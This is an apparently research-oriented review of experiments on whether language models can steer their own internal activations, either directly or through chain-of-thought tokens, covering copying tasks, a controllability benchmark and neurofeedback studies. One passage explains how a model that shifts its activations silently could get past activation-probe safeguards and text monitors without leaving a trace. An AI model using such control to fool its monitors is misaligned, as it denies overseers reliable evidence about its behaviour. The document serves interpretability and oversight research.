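# Reasoning tokens and scratchpads as a route by which language models change their own activations

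## How written reasoning feeds back into a model's activations

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To pick each token, it computes vectors of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text at every layer of the network. Researchers can read some information from these vectors, such as whether a sentence concerns a given topic or whether an answer is deceptive. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a chain of thought or scratchpad, and this reasoning becomes part of the text the model processes next. A model told to change something in its own activations can therefore process the same text differently, or it can write something first and then process the text it has added.

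In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) told models to copy a neutral sentence, such as one about finding a seat on a crowded bus, while thinking about bread, and to write nothing else. In Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, a number that tracks the concept of bread went up at nearly every token of the copied sentence. If the model first wrote a paragraph of reasoning about bread and then copied the sentence, the number would very probably go up on the copied sentence again.

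When the model copies the sentence directly, its own wording cannot explain the rise, because the experimenters supplied the sentence. The rise also does not seem to come merely from the word "bread" in the instruction, since "do not think about bread" contains the same word, and under that instruction the number stayed close to its level with no instruction. Something about the way the model processed the sentence therefore seems to have changed. The rise after the paragraph could have a simpler explanation, which is that the sentence now follows a lot of text about bread. A page from a cookbook might have had the same effect. How much of the rise this explains depends on how a model turns text into activations.

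### From tokens to activations and back

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that take in a sequence of tokens and predict the next one. Each token starts as a vector from a lookup table and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of this running sum as the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Layers pass information to one another through the stream. In two models, *Talking Heads* found features that earlier layers add along a few directions of the stream and later layers read.

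Each layer has two parts. A feed-forward part works on each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens, and it does so in four steps:

1. From the residual stream at each token, the layer computes a key and a value, which are two further vectors.
2. At the current token it also computes a query.
3. It compares the query with the keys of the current token and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights.
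4. It adds up the values according to those weights, and the sum (after one more linear map) goes into the current token's residual stream.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks the token with the highest score, or samples one with probabilities based on the scores, and appends it to the text. The new token then goes through the layers. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens can't change the keys and values of earlier ones. The software therefore stores these keys and values, called the cached states, instead of recomputing them.

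A reasoning token affects later activations along two paths. Its vector from the embedding lookup table enters at the bottom of the stack, and its keys and values are cached at every layer. At a given layer, a later token can attend only to what earlier tokens had computed by that same layer. Whatever a model computes in its upper layers is therefore available only to the upper layers afterwards, unless the model writes the result as a token, which every layer can then process. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation of why reasoning helps, which is that the model's depth limits how much work a single pass can do, and written tokens let many passes build on one another.

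### Reading a concept off the residual stream

The "bread number" is a readout, meaning a number that someone computes from activations. To get it, Kowalski and colleagues first needed a direction for bread. They ran the model on the prompt "Tell me about bread", took the residual stream at the last token, and subtracted the average of the same vector for 99 unrelated words. What remains, *c*, is the concept direction. For a token *t* with residual stream r(t) at the same layer, the readout is the projection

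p(t) = r(t) · ĉ = ‖r(t)‖ × cos θ

where ĉ is *c* scaled to length one, ‖r(t)‖ is the length of the residual vector and θ is the angle between the two. Averaging p(t) over the tokens of the copied sentence gives one number per trial.

The right-hand side of the formula shows that a readout can rise because the vector has turned towards bread or because it has grown longer. Some researchers use only the cosine, which ignores length, and this choice can change the result. When Kowalski and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B not to think about a concept, the cosine in late layers stayed above its normal level, but the vectors also shrank, so the projection was near normal.

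A probe works similarly, but its direction comes from training a small classifier on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and the readout is the classifier's score. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations over a sentence, projected the average onto such an axis and converted the result into one of two labels.

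A probe's readout depends only on the activation vector, not on how the vector was produced. Context alone can change the readout substantially. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) had models repeat one fixed sentence turn after turn while reporting a probe's score back to them. The scores of their safety probes drifted by tens of points on a 100-point scale over a session. They drifted just as much when the reported scores were random, so a readout can change without any skill on the model's part.

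### Why written and pasted text come to the same thing

Write s₁, s₂, … for the tokens and r(t, ℓ) for the residual stream at token t after layer ℓ. At the bottom, r(t, 0) depends only on the token s_t (and, in some designs, on its position). At each layer above,

r(t, ℓ) = r(t, ℓ−1) + attention(r(1, ℓ−1), …, r(t, ℓ−1)) + feed-forward

where the feed-forward term depends on the two terms before it. Suppose that at layer ℓ−1 the tokens up to each position determine everything at that position. Then the same holds at layer ℓ, because attention brings in only earlier positions. It holds at the bottom, so it holds all the way up. For a model with fixed weights, the tokens up to and including t determine every activation at t.

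Nothing in the formula refers to who chose the tokens. If a model writes a paragraph about bread, and someone later pastes the same paragraph into the same place after the same prompt, the activations on the bus sentence are the same in both runs. Random sampling makes no difference to this, since the draw only settles which token comes next. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who may add one word to the board before each reset. Whatever carries over has to be on the board. (Systems with latent reasoning, which feed a vector back in place of a word, fall outside the argument.)

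Researchers rely on this equivalence whenever they use teacher forcing, which means feeding a model text as if it had written it and recording the activations. Baldelli and colleagues, for example, had one model write sentences and teacher-forced them into another. The equivalence holds only if the preceding tokens are also the same. A chain of thought copied from a model's reasoning channel into a user's message follows different tokens, so its activations will differ.

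A model can sometimes tell inserted text from its own, but it does so by detecting that the text fits poorly with everything before it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the word "bread" as Claude Opus 4.1's reply where it did not belong, and the model afterwards disowned the word as an accident. If the model had sampled "bread" by chance in the same place, its activations would have been identical and it would have been just as likely to disown the word.

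There is a practical catch in the arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains, and software adds in a different order when it processes a text in one go than when it generates it token by token. Lorup (2026) measured the consequences in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, using a 14-billion-parameter model derived from Qwen2.5:

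| How the cached states came about | Difference from token-by-token states | Continuations that later diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, one token at a time | none, on 12 of 12 texts | 0 of 12 |
| One pass, 16-bit numbers (BF16) | about 1.2% | 166 of 200 |
| One pass, 32-bit numbers (FP32) | about 0.0004% | 0 of 200 |

The first row directly compares text the model wrote with the same text pasted in, and the activations matched to the last bit in all 48 layers. The architecture implies this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as expected. Twelve texts and one model family would be weak evidence for a more surprising claim. The 166 diverging continuations are more reason for caution. The 16-bit runs typically agreed for dozens of tokens before a rounding difference changed the choice between two closely matched words, and the texts differed from then on.

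Rounding alone rarely changes a probe's readout. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied batch size and numerical precision in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and counted how often a probe changed its verdict on the same example. The verdict changed in 0.076% of cases on prompts, where the text was identical, and in 12.9% of cases where the generated tokens had diverged. An experimenter who wants to replay a chain of reasoning should therefore feed the original tokens through the model one at a time, at the original precision, because generating the chain again may produce different text.

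### What the model contributes by writing

If pasted and written chains are equivalent, a model contributes through writing by choosing the tokens, and that contribution can be large. The choice depends on the model's activations, and the chosen tokens shape the activations that follow. Ji-An and colleagues noticed this loop in their experiment, where models wrote sentences on request. The generated tokens, once fed back as input, may "scaffold" the control that the experiment was meant to measure.

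However, a model can make a good selection without any knowledge of its own activations. To get a high score on a morality probe, it can write a sentence about helping a neighbour, which almost any reader could have suggested. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, call this the trivial mechanism and distinguish it from a metacognitive one, in which the model uses information about its internal states that the text does not reveal. They held the output sentence fixed to rule out the trivial mechanism.

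Reasoning tokens affect later computation through their cached states, which depend on the prompt and on computation the model did not write out, as well as on the words themselves. For example, a model might write "I will picture a warm loaf" once after an instruction to raise the bread readout and once after an instruction to lower it. The cached states for the sentence would differ because every token in it could attend to the instruction.

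*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) shows how much such states can hold. The experimenters transplanted activations from single tokens of a written solution to a school arithmetic problem into a run in which the same model answered directly. Sometimes the model then reached the right answer even though the written solution had been wrong. The information was therefore recoverable from the state, but the model may not have been using it when it wrote the solution. In Lindsey's experiment, a model does seem to draw on earlier states. When he added a vector for "bread" to the activations before the inserted word, the model accepted "bread" as its own intention. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes ordinary written reasoning as discarding everything a state represented except the chosen word. That is true of the vector that enters at the next position,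 but the cache keeps some of the other information.

The equivalence still holds. The cached states contain more than a reader could recover from the paragraph, but the model would compute all of it again from the prompt and the paragraph together. The equivalence is between whole texts, and putting the same chain after a different prompt changes the text.

### Internal control and output mediation

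Lindsey's criterion for introspection is that the influence of an internal state on a model's report "should not route through the model's sampled outputs". This criterion concerns reports, but it also applies to control. As a working definition, internal control is a change in the instructed direction that does not depend on tokens the model chose. Output mediation is a change caused by the model writing tokens and then reading them. Baldelli and colleagues use a broader definition of control, under which a model that picks its words by consulting its own activations also counts as controlling those activations. Whether the working definition is too narrow is debatable.

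By this definition, the rise during direct copying may be internal control. The rise after the paragraph could be output mediation, internal control, or both, because the instruction to think about bread is still in the context while the model copies the bus sentence. Pasting the model's own paragraph back in can check the software but can't show which explanation is true, because the equivalence guarantees the same readout in every case.

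Whether a model needs written reasoning to change its activations matters to anyone who uses activations as evidence about the model. Kowalski and colleagues note that frontier laboratories already run activation probes as safeguards. Probes are attractive partly because they should be harder to fool than monitors that read text. A model has to write innocent-looking reasoning to get past a text monitor, but it has to change what its activations encode to get past a probe. If it can do that only through written reasoning, a second monitor that reads the saved reasoning could find how it did so. If it can do it while copying an unrelated sentence about a bus, the transcript contains no trace. For a probe applied only to the final answer, a shifted score is equally wrong in both cases.

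## What models can change when the text is fixed

An experimenter has to fix the text to test whether a model can change its activations without help from its own words. The experimenter can have the model copy a given sentence, or prefill the reply by putting the sentence into the model's turn and recording the activations on it. Written and pasted text produce the same activations, so the two methods should agree as long as the copy is exact. Neither leaves room for reasoning before the sentence, unless the model has a separate reasoning channel. These tasks therefore provide the baseline for any claim about what reasoning adds.

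The size of the effect depends heavily on what information the model is given. When the instruction names a concept, nearly every model shows an effect, often a strong one. When the model gets only labels or scores and has to work out what to change, the effects are small, and many models show none.

### Copying one sentence while thinking of something else

Lindsey devised the copying task behind the bread example and ran it on Anthropic's Claude models, with sentences such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly". One prompt told the model to think about an unrelated word while writing the sentence, and the other told it not to. He drew the sentences and the words from lists of 50 each. He built a concept vector for each word, as described above for bread, and measured the cosine between this vector and the activations on every token of the sentence. As a baseline, he used the cosines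 for other words unrelated to the prompt.

Every Claude model he tried, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, represented the word above this floor when told to "think about" it, and more strongly than when told "don't think about" it. In most models, the word stayed somewhat above the floor even under "don't think about". In Opus 4.1, the effect often spiked on particular tokens, with no obvious pattern to which ones.

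Lindsey does not discuss reasoning modes in this experiment, but in the prompts in his appendix, the assistant's turn begins with the sentence, so no reasoning text came between the instruction and the tokens he measured.

In Opus 4.1, incentives produced very similar results to direct instructions. Lindsey replaced "think about aquariums" with "if you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded", and compared this with a version that ended in "punished". In other pairs of prompts, the consequence was that the experimenter would be happy or sad, or would donate to charity or to terrorist organisations.

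The two halves of such a pair differ in tone as well as in what they ask for, and a word might affect the activations more in a cheerful sentence than in a gloomy one. Lindsey therefore tried pairs that contrast in the same way but request nothing, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". One of these prompts differed from the incentive prompt by a single pronoun: "If I think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded." The gap between the positive and negative versions was much smaller, or disappeared. The activations thus depended on whether the model itself was supposed to think about aquariums, which is hard to explain by the presence of the word alone.

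Lindsey suggests a modest mechanism, which he did not test. Some attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention) probably pick up a little of everything earlier in the text, so a trace of "aquariums" will reach the copied sentence anyway. An instruction or incentive may mark something in the context as worth attending to, so that certain heads fetch more of it. He suspects that models developed this mechanism for the more ordinary task of talking about a topic on request, and that the copying task uses it too.

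The gap between the two instructions opens in the second half of the network and narrows towards the end. In the final layer, the concept was still above baseline in the Claude 3 models but had returned to baseline in Opus 4.1. A trace of "aquariums" in that layer would push the model slightly towards writing the word, which Lindsey calls a "motor impulse". In Opus 4.1 the concept is "silent" by comparison. Perhaps newer models have learned to keep a thought from affecting their output. Lindsey also suggests a more mundane explanation: a more capable model may predict the next word in the sentence with more confidence, so that the representation of that word overwhelms the others.

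### The same task in 25 open models

Kowalski and colleagues took the copying task to 25 open-weight models from seven families, with 4 to 744 billion parameters and release dates from 2024 to 2026. They used 50 sentences and ten concepts, and turned the task into the Activation Controllability Benchmark, which has six measures. Most of these rest on an effect size called d′. For one concept at one layer,

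d′ = (mean readout under the instruction − mean readout with no instruction) / SD

where the means run over the 50 sentences and SD is the standard deviation across sentences with no instruction. A d′ of 6 means that the instruction raised the readout by six times its ordinary variation from sentence to sentence. For the measure called Engage, they averaged d′ over the ten concepts at each layer and took the layer with the highest average. The other measures change what they compare, or which layer they use:

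| Measure | Comparison | Range over 25 models | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | "think about" against no instruction | 0.74 to 16.06 | 6.08 |
| Suppress | "do not think about" against no instruction (positive means below normal) | −0.35 to 1.45 | 0.17 |
| Dial Rank | whether readouts follow the order of four requested intensities (1 is perfect) | 0.35 to 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Temporal Control | the requested third of the sentence against the rest | −0.22 to 6.77 | 3.44 |
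| Coverage | Engage on the type of word where it is weakest | −0.54 to 4.03 | 1.78 |
| Layer Targeting | a layer's response when the prompt names it, against its response when the prompt names others | −0.035 to 0.054 | 0.034 |

Even a moderate rise can amount to 16 standard deviations here, because the measured presence of bread hardly varies across the fifty neutral sentences, which never mention it. Taking the best layer also raises the Engage and Suppress results slightly, because the highest result from many noisy layers would be above zero even if there were no effect.

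Most models could adjust the strength of a concept as well as switch it on. When the prompt asked them to think about bread "at intensity 3 out of 4", the readout usually fell between those for 2 and 4. Adverbs were less reliable. Compared with plain "think about", "think intensely" raised the readout in GLM 4.7 Flash but lowered it in Mistral Small 3.1. Models could also place a concept at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, most reliably at the end, but they were bad at starting or stopping at an exact point. They could not restrict it to punctuation or adjectives.

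No model could restrict the change to a named layer either. Whatever an earlier layer adds to the residual stream carries through to later layers, which alone would make a narrow peak difficult. Kowalski and colleagues also point out that control arises mostly in the deep half of the network, and layers there can't write to earlier ones. In 19 of the 25 models, Engage peaked in the last 15% of the layers.

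The effect was strongest on punctuation and on words such as "the", and weaker on nouns and verbs. Kowalski and colleagues find it plausible that spare capacity explains the difference. The vector at a noun has to carry a lot of information for the copy to succeed, while the vector at a comma needs to carry less and so has more room to represent bread.

Suppression is harder to interpret. Gemma 4 31B pushed concepts 1.45 standard deviations below their normal level, but no other model got past 0.56, and six ended up slightly above normal. For most models, "do not think about bread" brings the readout back to roughly where it would be if bread had never come up, so a monitor that looks for the concept will usually miss it. Since the prompt does mention bread, the model has presumably suppressed something. It isn't clear how much, because the benchmark has no prompt that mentions bread in passing,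 without asking for anything, to show how far the word alone raises the readout. The readout also has little room to fall below normal, since a sentence about a bus has little to do with bread.

Lindsey found a remaining trace of the word under "don't think about" more often than Kowalski and colleagues did, but the two results are compatible because the methods differed. He measured cosine similarity, which ignores vector length and so misses the shrinking that Kowalski and colleagues saw in Gemma 3 27B. He also used other words as his baseline, while they used the same word with no instruction.

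### How much weight the overall score can bear

To rank the models, Kowalski and colleagues combined the six measures into one score, S. They rescaled each measure to a number p that is 0.5 for no control and 1 for full control. If s is a model's value on a d′ measure and D is the value that counts as full control, then

p = ½ + s / (2D)

S = 2 × (geometric mean of the six p) − 1

D is 1 for Dial Rank, which can't exceed 1. The scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538, where 0 means no control and 1 means perfect control.

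A score's distance from 1 is not very informative. For three of the measures, D lies just above the best result in the panel, so "full control" on those measures means roughly matching the best current model. The geometric mean also heavily penalises a low result on any one measure. A model with p = 1 on four measures, but with neither suppression nor layer targeting, would get an S of only about 0.59, which is close to the top score of 0.538.

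More surprisingly, Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, although it is one of the oldest and smallest models in the panel. Size did not predict the score, and within most families the newer models scored lower. Lindsey had similarly found that earlier and less capable Claude models typically showed a larger gap between "think" and "don't think". The two GPT-OSS models, which write some reasoning before they copy, scored lowest. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may be responsible for the decline in recent models, or that these models now exert control in ways the readout misses. There is little evidence yet for either explanation.

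Ordinary training seems to produce the ability. Kowalski and colleagues ran the benchmark on published versions of two Olmo models saved throughout training. S rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pre-training to about 0.38 by the end. Training the models to follow instructions and chat then raised it only slightly, to 0.42 for one model and 0.40 for the other.

### Text that was not quite fixed

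Kowalski and colleagues counted a copy if it was at least 85% similar to the original on a standard measure of string similarity, so copies could contain small errors. The bus sentence with a stray "bread" in the middle, for example, would score about 95%. Such errors could raise the average readout, but they are unlikely to explain the main result. In the bus example, the readout was higher at nearly every token of the copy, and a stray word can affect only the tokens from that point on.

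The problem is more serious in another experiment by Kowalski and colleagues, in which the text was not fixed. They prompted Gemma 3 27B to differentiate a polynomial several times and factor the result while thinking about a given concept. The 800 problems covered five levels of difficulty, and accuracy fell from 96% at the easiest to 11% at the hardest. Their readout was the rise in the instructed concept minus the average rise in 29 other concepts.

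The instructed concept stayed elevated at most difficulty levels, although at the hardest level the confidence interval included zero. The elevation declined slightly as difficulty increased, but this trend may be due to chance (−0.026 d′ per level, 95% interval −0.043 to +0.011). Thinking about a concept did not reduce the model's accuracy. A model appears able to hold a concept in mind about as well during demanding work as while copying.

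But the model wrote its own solutions, and Kowalski and colleagues don't describe matching the wording across conditions. If a solution mentioned bread, that alone would change the activations on the rest of the solution. Subtracting the other 29 concepts removes a general shift in the activations but not the effect of a remark about bread. Algebra solutions are less likely than essays to include such remarks, so the effect of wording may be small. The experiment can't count as evidence about fixed text until someone feeds the solutions from the no-instruction condition back in under each of the other prompts and measures the readout on the same words.

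### Control, or a note about the task?

The copying results may show only that the model is keeping track of its instructions, which it must do to follow them. While it copies the bus sentence, its activations plausibly represent something like "side topic: bread; strength: 3 out of 4", and the bread direction may be detecting that representation. Different prompts would then simply put the model into different states, and calling this "control" would be an overstatement.

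On this reading, suppression also looks less like forgetting. A model that obeys "do not think about bread" has to retain information about what to avoid, and "avoid bread" may lie along quite different directions from "bread". If so, a readout at its normal level shows only that the information is no longer in the form the readout measures.

One can reply that doing the task consists of keeping such a note and acting on it. When a model rephrases its written reasoning on request, people readily say that it controls its reasoning, without asking which internal steps led to the change. In Lindsey's control prompts, the models also respond differently to a request to think about aquariums than to a mere remark about them. A stricter test could require a model to shift its activations without being told to, because doing so helps with some other task. The result would be worth knowing, but it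 would concern what a model tends to do more than what it is able to do.

The results meet the working definition of internal control whether or not the deflationary reading is correct, though that reading limits what one can conclude from them. A rise in activation along the bread direction is evidence that the model has understood an instruction and that its processing reflects this, but not that it has inspected its activations. Lindsey acknowledges that this kind of control may not require introspective awareness.

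The note would be a less natural explanation if, while copying, the model worked out something that the instruction does not contain. Baldelli and colleagues cite an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in which the model was told to silently count the characters in each line of a passage, and the correct number appeared in its activations. A bread direction could pick up the word "bread" from the prompt, but the prompt doesn't state the number of characters. The model might compute such counts anyway, so the crucial comparison is with the same passage and no request to count.

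### When the prompt gives only labels

In the copying experiments, the prompt names the concept. Ji-An and colleagues' earlier implicit control task was harder because the prompt instead gave up to 256 example sentences, each labelled 0 or 1. A sentence got a 1 if the model's own activations on it lay above the median along some axis. One axis separated morally acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. The others were principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, which may not match any concept a person could name.

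After the examples, the prompt told the model to imitate the behaviour of either label 1 or label 0 in its next reply. The experimenters then filled in that reply with a random sentence from the dataset, whereas in the companion task, explicit control, the model wrote the reply. Whatever the label, the sentence was equally likely to describe something good or bad, so a systematic difference in the projection between the labels had to come from how the model processed the sentence.

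They expressed this difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the mean projections under the two instructions divided by the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. They also ran every comparison with the labels swapped to make sure a model was not just reacting to the digits.

Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, shifted their activations in the instructed direction, but much less than when they wrote the sentence themselves. The effect on the morality axis was close to zero in early layers, increased with depth and model size, and was larger in Llama than in Qwen. It fell sharply at the last layer, much as the concept did in Opus 4.1. The control was also imprecise. Prompts aimed at one of the first 32 principal components moved that component more than the average component, but prompts aimed at the 128th or later did not.

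Aoki and colleagues object that a prefilled reply doesn't stop the model from planning a different one. The examples make it fairly obvious that label 1 goes with kind behaviour. A model told to imitate label 1 may plan a kind reply, and when the experimenters insert a sentence about cheating in an exam instead, the activations on that sentence may still reflect the planned reply. The morality projection would then rise even though the model had used only what a person could work out from reading the prompt.

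This seems right, and Lindsey raises the same worry about his own experiment, where a model might be preparing to talk about aquariums. His prompts at least make clear that it should write only the sentence. However, the objection concerns privileged access, meaning whether the model used information about its activations that the text does not reveal. It gives no reason to think that written text caused the shift. A plan the model never writes down is an internal state, so if it changes the activations on a fixed sentence, the change is internal by the working definition. Implicit control therefore remains a valid baseline for studying what reasoning tokens add.

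### When the prompt gives only a score

Aoki and colleagues designed their own test, in which a model had to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and received a score between 0 and 100 after each turn. They instructed the model to maximise the score but deliberately gave no hint of how it was calculated. In one condition, the score was a probe's estimate of, for example, how likely the sentence was to be positive. In another, it was 100 minus that estimate, and in a control condition it was random. A model that can use the feedback should raise the probe's output in the first condition and lower it in the second.

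The experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion, with thinking mode switched off for the Qwen3 models. On the sentiment data, the probe's output in the middle layer rose gradually in all three conditions, even where a rise lowered the score. The analysis therefore compared the two informative conditions at the final turn. The gap between them was statistically significant and in the right direction in 45 of 120 settings.

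Only half of the 120 tests concern activations. The rest concern the model's answers, outside the session, to questions such as whether the sentence was negative or positive. Success also varied by model and by concept. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 19 of its 30 settings and Qwen3-32B in only 6 of 30, while tests of sentiment succeeded in 24 of 40 settings and tests of factual truth in 8 of 40. All the effect sizes were below 0.5 standard deviations, which Aoki and colleagues call small. These effect sizes are not directly comparable with a d′ of 6 or 14 from the copying task, because the denominators are different.

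Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models do not demonstrate reliable control. That is a fair judgement about consistency, but it does not mean there was no effect. They corrected for the number of tests, so few of the 45 successes should be flukes. The task also requires the model to work out from a string of numbers what earns a high score, and then to change it. A model could fail at the first step and still be able to do the second. Aoki and colleagues say that failure on their task does not rule out the ability.

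### Neurofeedback with stricter controls

The method has its name from neuroscience. In neurofeedback experiments people watch a signal derived from their own brain activity and learn to raise or lower it. Baldelli and colleagues built the most careful version for language models so far. The first message of a session tells the model to maximise or to minimise a score. In each turn there is a sentence in the model's name, followed by a message with the score of that sentence, which is a readout of the model's activations. If the readout moves in the instructed direction, they see three possible explanations:

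1. The model chooses sentences using clues in the conversation about what scores well. This is what Aoki and colleagues call the trivial mechanism.
2. The model chooses sentences by drawing on its own activations.
3. The model changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it.

In Experiment 1 a model writes the sentences, so all three explanations are possible. In Experiment 2 the experimenters prefill the same sentence at every turn, so a change in processing is the only possible explanation. The model generates no tokens, so there is no reasoning text.

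They used 42 readouts and chose most of them to be hard to guess from the text. Six come from probes for sentiment, morality and truthfulness. The rest include random directions among the principal components, directions that a separate text-encoding model could not reconstruct from the words, and measures of how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next. They rescaled every readout so that typical sentences score around 50 and the 1st and 99th percentiles are 100 points apart.

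Because readouts drift during a session whatever the scores, each real session has control sessions with the same instructions and the same sentence, in which the displayed scores are random numbers from 0 to 100. Subtracting the control readout gives the effect of real feedback:

effect = readout with real scores − readout with random scores

This is not enough, because real scores differ from random ones in more than their connection to the activations. They tend to stay similar from one turn to the next, while random scores jump about, and a run of steady numbers might shift a readout by itself. Baldelli and colleagues saw signs of this in two Qwen3 models, where real feedback moved the readouts the same way whether the goal was to raise or to lower the score. Their final measure, the objective difference, removes such shifts:

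objective difference = effect under "maximise" − effect under "minimise"

Suppose that real feedback raises a readout by 3 points when the model should maximise it, and by 2 points when the model should minimise it. The objective difference is only 1 point, because the readout rises by at least 2 points under either objective. Someone who saw only the 3-point rise could mistake all of it for control.

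Experiment 2 tested ten open-weight models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, using 40 sentences and 30 turns per session. Seven of the models showed no control. In Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, the objective difference was positive and statistically significant, but at most about 2 points on the 100-point scale. The largest shifts were an order of magnitude bigger when models could choose their sentences. In some sessions, Baldelli and colleagues explained in the prompt how the score is computed, but this rarely helped.

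The three positive results are the best evidence so far that a model can use feedback to change how it processes a fixed text. But they are averages over all 42 readouts, so they could reflect a larger effect on a few readouts and very little on the rest. Explaining the score made little difference, which is not very surprising. A model can't act on a description of a random direction among the principal components the way it can act on an instruction like "Think about bread".

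Kowalski and colleagues also tested six of the ten models, and the two sets of results don't match. Qwen 3.5 9B and Olmo 3.1 32B have fairly high controllability scores (0.456 and 0.402) but showed no control in the feedback sessions. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B have low scores (0.249 and 0.136) but showed some control. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the two tasks probably don't measure the same ability.

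The baseline for measuring what reasoning adds therefore depends on whether the model is given a named concept or an unexplained score. With a named concept, most models already respond strongly without reasoning, so any gain from reasoning would have to be measured against that strong response. With an unexplained score, the baseline is close to zero, so a gain would be easier to see but harder to interpret, because a model that reasons in writing might only have become better at guessing what the score rewards.

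## What models can change by choosing their words

When the sentences were fixed, feedback moved a model's activations by at most about two points on a 100-point scale. When models wrote their own sentences, similar feedback moved them by as much as 24 points. Some increase is inevitable, because different words produce different activations no matter who picks them. It is less clear whether a model finds the right words by drawing on its own activations or by learning from the conversation what scores well, as any reader could. These results may also not carry over to reasoning, because models have much less freedom in writing their chain of thought than in writing a reply.

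### Writing a sentence to match a label

In their explicit control task, Ji-An and colleagues measured the model on a sentence it wrote itself. As in implicit control, the model first saw the labelled examples and an instruction to imitate one label without copying an example. The user messages between the examples read only "Say something", so the model could learn what the labels meant only from the examples.

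The experimenters again expressed the gap between "imitate 1" and "imitate 0" as Cohen's d. They ran the task 100 times for each combination of axis, layer and number of examples, using five layers that ranged from the bottom of the network to the top.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect grew with the number of examples. It was largest on the axis that separates moral from immoral behaviour, smaller on the first few principal components, and smaller still on late ones such as the 512th. The effect varied with depth, model size and model family in much the same way as in implicit control. Llama 3.1 70B sometimes wrote sentences with more extreme projections than usual, in both directions, although it was never prompted to write anything extreme.

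Even when a model chooses its words freely, it has only coarse control over any particular direction in its activations. Prompts were more precise than in the implicit task, but they still failed to single out the 128th principal component or later ones. Oddly, prompts aimed at an early component usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other axes did. A likely reason is that sentences that fit different labels differ in many ways, so rewriting a sentence to fit a label changes many other directions too.

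Explicit control was consistently stronger than implicit control, and Ji-An and colleagues conclude that the freely generated tokens account for a substantial part of it. The direction of this result is hardly in doubt, but Cohen's d may exaggerate its size. If an instruction shifts the average projection by 2 units, d is 2 when the projections under each instruction have a standard deviation of 1 unit, but only 0.5 when the standard deviation is 4. In the implicit task the sentences came at random from a mixture of good and bad deeds, so their projections must have varied a lot under either instruction. A model that writes to fit a label probably produces sentences that resemble one another, so the same shift would give a larger d in the explicit task.

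Another of their tasks suggests how the models do it. After the labelled examples, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence. Llama 3.1 8B got better at this with more examples. It did best on the morality axis and better on early components than on late ones, the same ranking as for control. A model that has learned which sentences get a 1 can write another such sentence, which is the trivial mechanism that Aoki and colleagues suspected. So explicit control may be limited by how well the model learns what the labels mean. The parallel doesn't prove this, however, since a model might also read its own activations to predict the labels. Testing it would require a writer with no access to the activations that determine the score.

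### Letting another model do the writing

Baldelli and colleagues built such a test in their Experiment 1. One model, the writer, writes sentences and receives their scores, which are computed from the activations of another model, the subject. The experimenters teacher-force each sentence into the subject after the same conversation, so the subject processes the sentence exactly as if it had generated it. The writer can therefore influence the score only through its choice of sentences.

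The five models were Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Each wrote for itself and for each of the others, making 25 pairs. A session opened with one of 20 sentences from web text, chosen because their readouts lay near the middle of the scale and could move either way. The writer then produced a sentence of 10 to 20 words on every turn up to the twentieth, trying to make the score as high or as low as possible. With 42 readouts, two objectives, an explained or unexplained score, and real or random feedback, there were 168,000 sessions.

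It is hard to predict by intuition which sentences will change a readout. In one session, Qwen3.5-27B wrote sentences to try to raise a readout of its own activations along a random direction among the principal components. A sentence about an ancient library full of secrets scored 78, but the next one, about a glowing artifact that whispers ancient secrets, scored 21.

A raw comparison of writers would be misleading. A model might move its own readouts a long way because it is good at the game, or because its readouts are easy for anyone to move. Baldelli and colleagues therefore split each shift into parts:

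shift(W → S) ≈ m + a(W) + b(S)

The shift is the difference between real and random feedback, counted as positive when it goes in the instructed direction. The term m is the average over all pairs of different models. The writer's competence a(W) describes how much better or worse than average W does with any subject, and the subject's susceptibility b(S) describes how much more or less than average the readouts of S move under any writer. They estimated these terms from the 20 pairs in which writer and subject differ, and used them to predict how far each model should move its own readouts. Any remainder is the diagonal excess, so called because the self-writing pairs lie on the diagonal of the grid:

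excess(S) = shift(S → S) − max(0, m + a(S) + b(S))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average shift is 5 points. If a model writes 7 points better than average and its readouts move 2 points more easily than average, the formula predicts that it will move its own readouts by 5 + 7 + 2 = 14 points. If it moves them by 20, the excess of 6 would suggest that it used its own activations to help choose its sentences. The formula replaces negative predictions with zero. Otherwise, a model predicted to move its readouts by −3 points would get credit for an excess of 3 if it didn't move them at all.

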